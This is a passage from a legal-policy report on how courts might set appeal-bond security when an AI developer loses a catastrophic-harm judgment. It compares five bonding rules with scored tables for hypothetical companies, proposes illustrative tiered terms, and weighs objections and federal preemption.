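No enacted AI law appears to set terms for an appeal bond. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires annual outside audits but gives victims no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

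Several drafts in Congress would expand liability:

- The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some obstacles to third-party lawsuits against AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
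- The Trump America AI Act, another Senate draft, would make developers and deployers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).
- A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

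None of these drafts appears to include bonding terms, so for now a developer that lost a catastrophic-harm case would face the ordinary rules.

### How to score a bonding rule

A good rule should leave victims with little uncollected if they win the appeal, and should cost the developer little if it wins. The score below combines the two in dollars, so a lower score is better:

**score = 0.7 × victims' expected loss + 0.3 × developer's cost**

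The weights assume a 70% chance that the appellate court affirms the judgment. This is close to the two-thirds of Illinois civil judgments that stood unchanged, according to supporters of caps. The developer's cost counts only if the developer wins the appeal, because a developer that loses was delaying payment of money it owed.

The victims' expected loss depends on whether the developer fails before it pays:

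**victims' expected loss = chance of failure × (J − amount recovered)**

**amount recovered = S + (A − S) × (J − S) ÷ (J − S + O)**

*J* is the judgment without interest, and *S* is the security. *A* is the proceeds from the failed developer's assets, including the security, and *O* is what the developer owes other creditors. Victims take the security first and share the remaining assets with the other creditors. If the security covers the whole judgment, the victims lose nothing.

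For the hypothetical developer, the calculation uses these assumptions:

- If it gets a stay, it has a one-in-four chance of failing before it pays $15 billion. It would certainly fail if a $100 billion judgment survived.
- It can raise at most $10 billion in cash for security, as in the more hopeful case described earlier. If a rule requires more, it gets no stay and goes bankrupt.
- Its assets bring $27 billion if it fails, and it owes other creditors $30 billion.
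- Tying up cash costs it 5% a year, or 10% over the appeal.
- If the security requirement bankrupts it and it then wins, its owners lose its $30 billion of net assets.

The one-in-four figure is a guess, because the developer's survival depends on whether investors will fund it after a $15 billion verdict.

With $10 billion in security, for example, victims would recover $12.4 billion from a failed developer and lose $2.6 billion. That loss has a one-in-four chance of occurring, so the expected loss is about $640 million. Tying up the cash would cost the developer $1 billion, so the score is 0.7 × $640 million + 0.3 × $1 billion, or about $750 million.

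A dollar lost by an injured person counts the same here as a dollar lost by a shareholder. Many people would reasonably give the injured person's loss more weight.

A dollar score leaves out three concerns. Victims of the same disaster should get similar treatment, the judge should be able to apply the rule without a second trial, and neither side should be able to change the bond amount with a tactical move.

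### Five rules compared

The five rules are full security, a $25 million cap, a cap of half the debtor's net worth, full security with an economic-harm exemption, and a tiered rule.

The tiered rule starts with security for compensatory damages and interest. A very strong company posts a tenth of that amount, and most others post all of it. A company that cannot post the full amount posts as much cash as it can, adds liens on equipment, and accepts limits on its finances. The hypothetical developer would post $10 billion in cash and pledge equipment that the judge counts at $5 billion, though the calculation assumes the equipment sells for half that amount.

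| Rule | Security required | Victims' expected loss if they win the appeal | Developer's cost if it wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full security | $16.5bn, which it cannot post | $6bn | $30bn | $13.2bn |
| $25m cap | $25m | $1.5bn | $3m | $1.05bn |
| 50% net-worth cap | $15bn, which it cannot post | $6bn | $30bn | $13.2bn |
| Economic-harm exemption | $10bn | $0.64bn | $1bn | $0.75bn |
| Tiered rule | $10bn in cash, plus liens | $0.35bn | $1.03bn | $0.55bn |

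Full security does worst for both sides, because a developer that can't post the bond goes bankrupt. In practice, the creditor might accept less security to avoid this, as Pennzoil offered to do just before Texaco filed for bankruptcy, so the $13.2 billion is a worst case.

The exemption's score assumes the judge works out that the developer can afford $10 billion. A Texas-style exemption, which ignores the creditor's risk, could reduce the security almost to zero, and its score would then be close to that of the $25 million cap.

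The next table adds a $100 billion judgment and two other companies. The small developer has $2 billion in assets, including $1.5 billion in cash, and $1 billion in liabilities. It owes a $1 billion judgment and can post $600 million. It has the same one-in-four chance of failing, and if it failed, its assets would bring $1 billion. The diversified company has $300 billion in net assets and $100 billion in cash, and it can buy a bond for 1% a year without collateral. It has a one-in-200 chance of failing, and if it failed, victims would recover half of any unsecured sum. Two-thirds of each judgment is compensatory.

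| Rule | Invented developer, $15bn | Invented developer, $100bn | Small developer, $1bn | Diversified company, $15bn | Gap between victims, per dollar owed | Ease of proof | Main opening for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full security | $13.2bn | $64.5bn | $650m | $99m | None | Easy | Creditor threatens bankruptcy to force a settlement |
| $25m cap | $1.05bn | $55.5bn | $87m | $26m | Almost none | Easiest | Parties combine or split judgments |
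| 50% net-worth cap | $13.2bn | $64.5bn | $73m | $99m | None | Hard | Accounting choices |
| Economic-harm exemption | $0.75bn | $54.4bn | $68m | $99m | 44 cents | Hard | Gloomy forecasts |
| Tiered rule | $0.55bn | $54.0bn | $64m | $31m | None, if victims share the security | Hardest | Gloomy forecasts and inflated equipment values |

For a $100 billion judgment, the choice of rule makes little difference to the victims. They lose between $77 billion and $79 billion under every rule, because the developer never had enough money to pay them. The exemption and the tiered rule do slightly better only if investors would put in $10 billion after a verdict that size, which is doubtful. Only security posted in advance could help these victims much.

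The net-worth cap works fairly well for the small developer because most of its assets are cash, so it can afford the required $500 million. The invented developer has most of its wealth in other assets, so the same rule bankrupts it. A legislature that wants affordable security should consider cash as well as net worth.

A large bond is mostly a waste for the diversified company, which would pay $330 million in fees to protect victims from an expected loss of less than $40 million. The $25 million cap scores best for this company, with the tiered rule close behind.

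The column on the gap between victims is based on a scenario in which a second group also wins $15 billion from the hypothetical developer, which then fails. With $10 billion in security for the first group alone, that group would recover 78 cents on the dollar and the later group 34 cents. Under the $25 million cap, both would recover about 45 cents. Under the tiered rule, both would recover 59 cents if they shared the security, so a rule can treat the groups equally and still require strong security.

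### Which assumptions change the ranking

The tiered rule's lead over the $25 million cap depends on four assumptions about the hypothetical developer. The cap wins if any one of these is true and the others stay as they were:

- The developer's chance of failing during the appeal is below about 10%.
- The chance that the appellate court affirms is below about 47%.
- Posting the security raises the developer's chance of failing by more than about five percentage points.
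- The developer's owners would lose far more than $30 billion in a failure, and posting the security makes failure even slightly more likely. If they would lose $50 billion, the limit is about three percentage points.

The security's effect on the developer's survival matters most. Putting $10 billion in escrow could easily make a developer with little cash five percentage points more likely to fail. Before ordering security of that size, a judge should ask investors and lenders, under oath if necessary, how it would affect their willingness to fund the company.

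Full security looks much better if the developer can raise the money. If investors would supply $16.5 billion, every rule except the $25 million cap would score between $450 million and $500 million. Those differences are too small to favor any of these rules, so full security would be the sensible choice because it is easy to apply.

The net-worth cap's score also depends on whether the court deducts the judgment from the developer's net worth. If it did, the developer could post the resulting $7.5 billion bond, and the score would improve from $13.2 billion to about $860 million. A rule this sensitive to how a court treats one liability is a poor choice for judgments of this size.

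The tiered rule does only slightly better than the exemption, and its advantage comes from the liens. If the pledged equipment were worthless, the two would be almost equal. A judge with broad discretion could demand the same liens under the exemption. The main reason to write the tiers into a statute is so that both sides know in advance what the judge will require.

### Illustrative terms for a tiered rule

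The terms below are original to this report and do not come from any bill. They build on Rendleman's compromise between full security and a cap.

1. **Scope.** The rule applies to any money judgment above $1 billion, against any kind of defendant.
2. **Base amount.** The base amount is the compensatory damages plus interest on them for the expected length of the appeal.
3. **Strong debtors.** A debtor whose free cash and listed securities are at least three times all known claims from the same event posts 10% of the base amount. If they fall below twice those claims, it posts the rest within ten days.
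4. **Other debtors.** Every other debtor posts the full base amount in cash, Treasury bills, a letter of credit or a surety bond.
5. **Hardship.** A debtor that proves it cannot post the base amount and stay in business posts as much as it can and gives liens on its equipment. Within six months, it must show signed commitments for the money it needs to operate until the appeal ends. Otherwise the judge may end the stay.
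6. **Punitive damages and civil penalties.** The debtor secures these with liens and financial conditions instead of cash, unless the judge finds that it is moving assets out of reach.
7. **Conditions.** During the stay, the debtor pays no dividends, buys back no shares, and transfers nothing valuable to affiliates for less than fair value. It reports its cash to the creditor every month.
8. **Review.** The judge reviews the security every six months, and sooner if the debtor raises more than $1 billion, has less than six months of cash, or wins a reduction of the award.
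9. **Other victims.** A trustee holds the security for everyone with a claim from the same event who files by the court's deadline. Each group that wins first receives only its proportionate share.

The invented developer's base amount is $11 billion, but it can post only $10 billion, so it would use the hardship term. Anthropic has roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its IPO. If it owed the same judgment and faced no other claims, it would count as a strong debtor and post $1.1 billion. It would have to post another $9.9 billion if its free funds fell below twice the claims.

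The review can increase or reduce the security. If the hypothetical developer raised $20 billion in the eighth month, it would have to add the missing $1 billion in cash. If a court cut the compensatory damages from $10 billion to $5 billion, the base amount would fall to $5.5 billion and the developer could take back $4.5 billion.

Securing punitive damages with liens instead of cash is a compromise, because a court may reduce the damages but they still need to deter. The liens give the creditor a claim on specific property, and the developer cannot defeat that claim by mortgaging the property to someone else during the appeal. Liens would protect the creditor less if the developer rented most of its computers, as many do.

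### Objections from developers and victims

A developer's best objection is that the rule could cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Lenders may avoid a company whose equipment is under lien and whose customers know it is struggling. Monthly reports could leak. Given the five-point limit, this effect doesn't have to be large to outweigh the benefit to victims. The hardship term lets the judge reduce the cash required, but it helps only if the judge understands the company's finances well enough to know by how much.

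A developer could add that the rule gives too much weight to a verdict that may be wrong. In Texas, the developer's security would rise from $25 million to $10 billion. But the rule would not have blocked the appeals in two large tobacco cases, *Engle* and *Price*. The $145 billion *Engle* award was all punitive, so the companies would have secured it with liens rather than cash. In *Price*, the compensatory damages were $7.1 billion before interest, slightly more than the $6.8 billion that Philip Morris posted before winning its appeal. A financially weaker company could have struggled to secure that much.

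Victims could object that strong debtors post too little. An AI company's cash can shrink quickly, and a second disaster could add claims just as customers left. If the debtor must post the rest of the security once its free funds fall below twice the claims, there should usually be time to act. This safeguard would fail if the company's accounts were wrong or it hid the decline, so the monthly reports should come from an independent accountant whom the judge chooses and the debtor pays.

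The first group to win has a different complaint, because it must share security that its own lawsuit produced. If its members are seriously injured, they may need the money now, while other victims have not yet proved their claims. A short filing deadline would help, and the court should have medical costs paid from the security first. But without sharing, a later victim with the same injury would recover less than half as much because of a slower court.

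Victims will also point out that the developer controls most of the evidence about what it can afford. This is the rule's main weakness, and the hardship exemption has it too. Putting the burden of proof on the developer and requiring signed letters from investors would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Conflict with federal law

A state can set this rule for its own courts, but a federal judge would apply Rule 62. The diversified company would have a strong reason to ask a federal court to use the state rule, since it would post $1.1 billion instead of $16.5 billion. Whether the state rule would apply in federal court is unsettled, as it is for state caps. A federal judge could adopt most of the rule's terms without deciding that question, because Rule 62 allows security other than a bond. The exception is payment to later victims, which would probably need the first group's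 consent or a federal statute.

Congress may also override state AI laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not override generally applicable laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, reports that the bill's sponsor expects it to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

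A bonding rule would probably survive that bill, since security for a judgment is outside all three areas. The duty to report cash would probably survive too, because it concerns the debtor's finances rather than the risks of its models. The effects of other proposals are harder to predict. OpenAI's framework would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks," a phrase that Khan expects to cause years of litigation unless Congress defines it carefully.

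The illustrative rule covers every defendant that owes more than $1 billion, including oil companies and drugmakers, mainly because a rule for AI developers alone would be an easier target for federal preemption. Opponents could also object that the state is treating one group of defendants differently without a good reason. The disadvantage of the broader rule is that more industries would lobby against it.

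Bankruptcy law imposes a firmer limit, because a state cannot change the order in which a federal bankruptcy court pays creditors. A clause that gave later victims priority only after the developer went bankrupt would probably fail. Instead, the trustee should hold the security for all the victims from the day the developer posts it. Even then, the bankruptcy court might undo the posting as a preference if the developer made it shortly before the bankruptcy filing.
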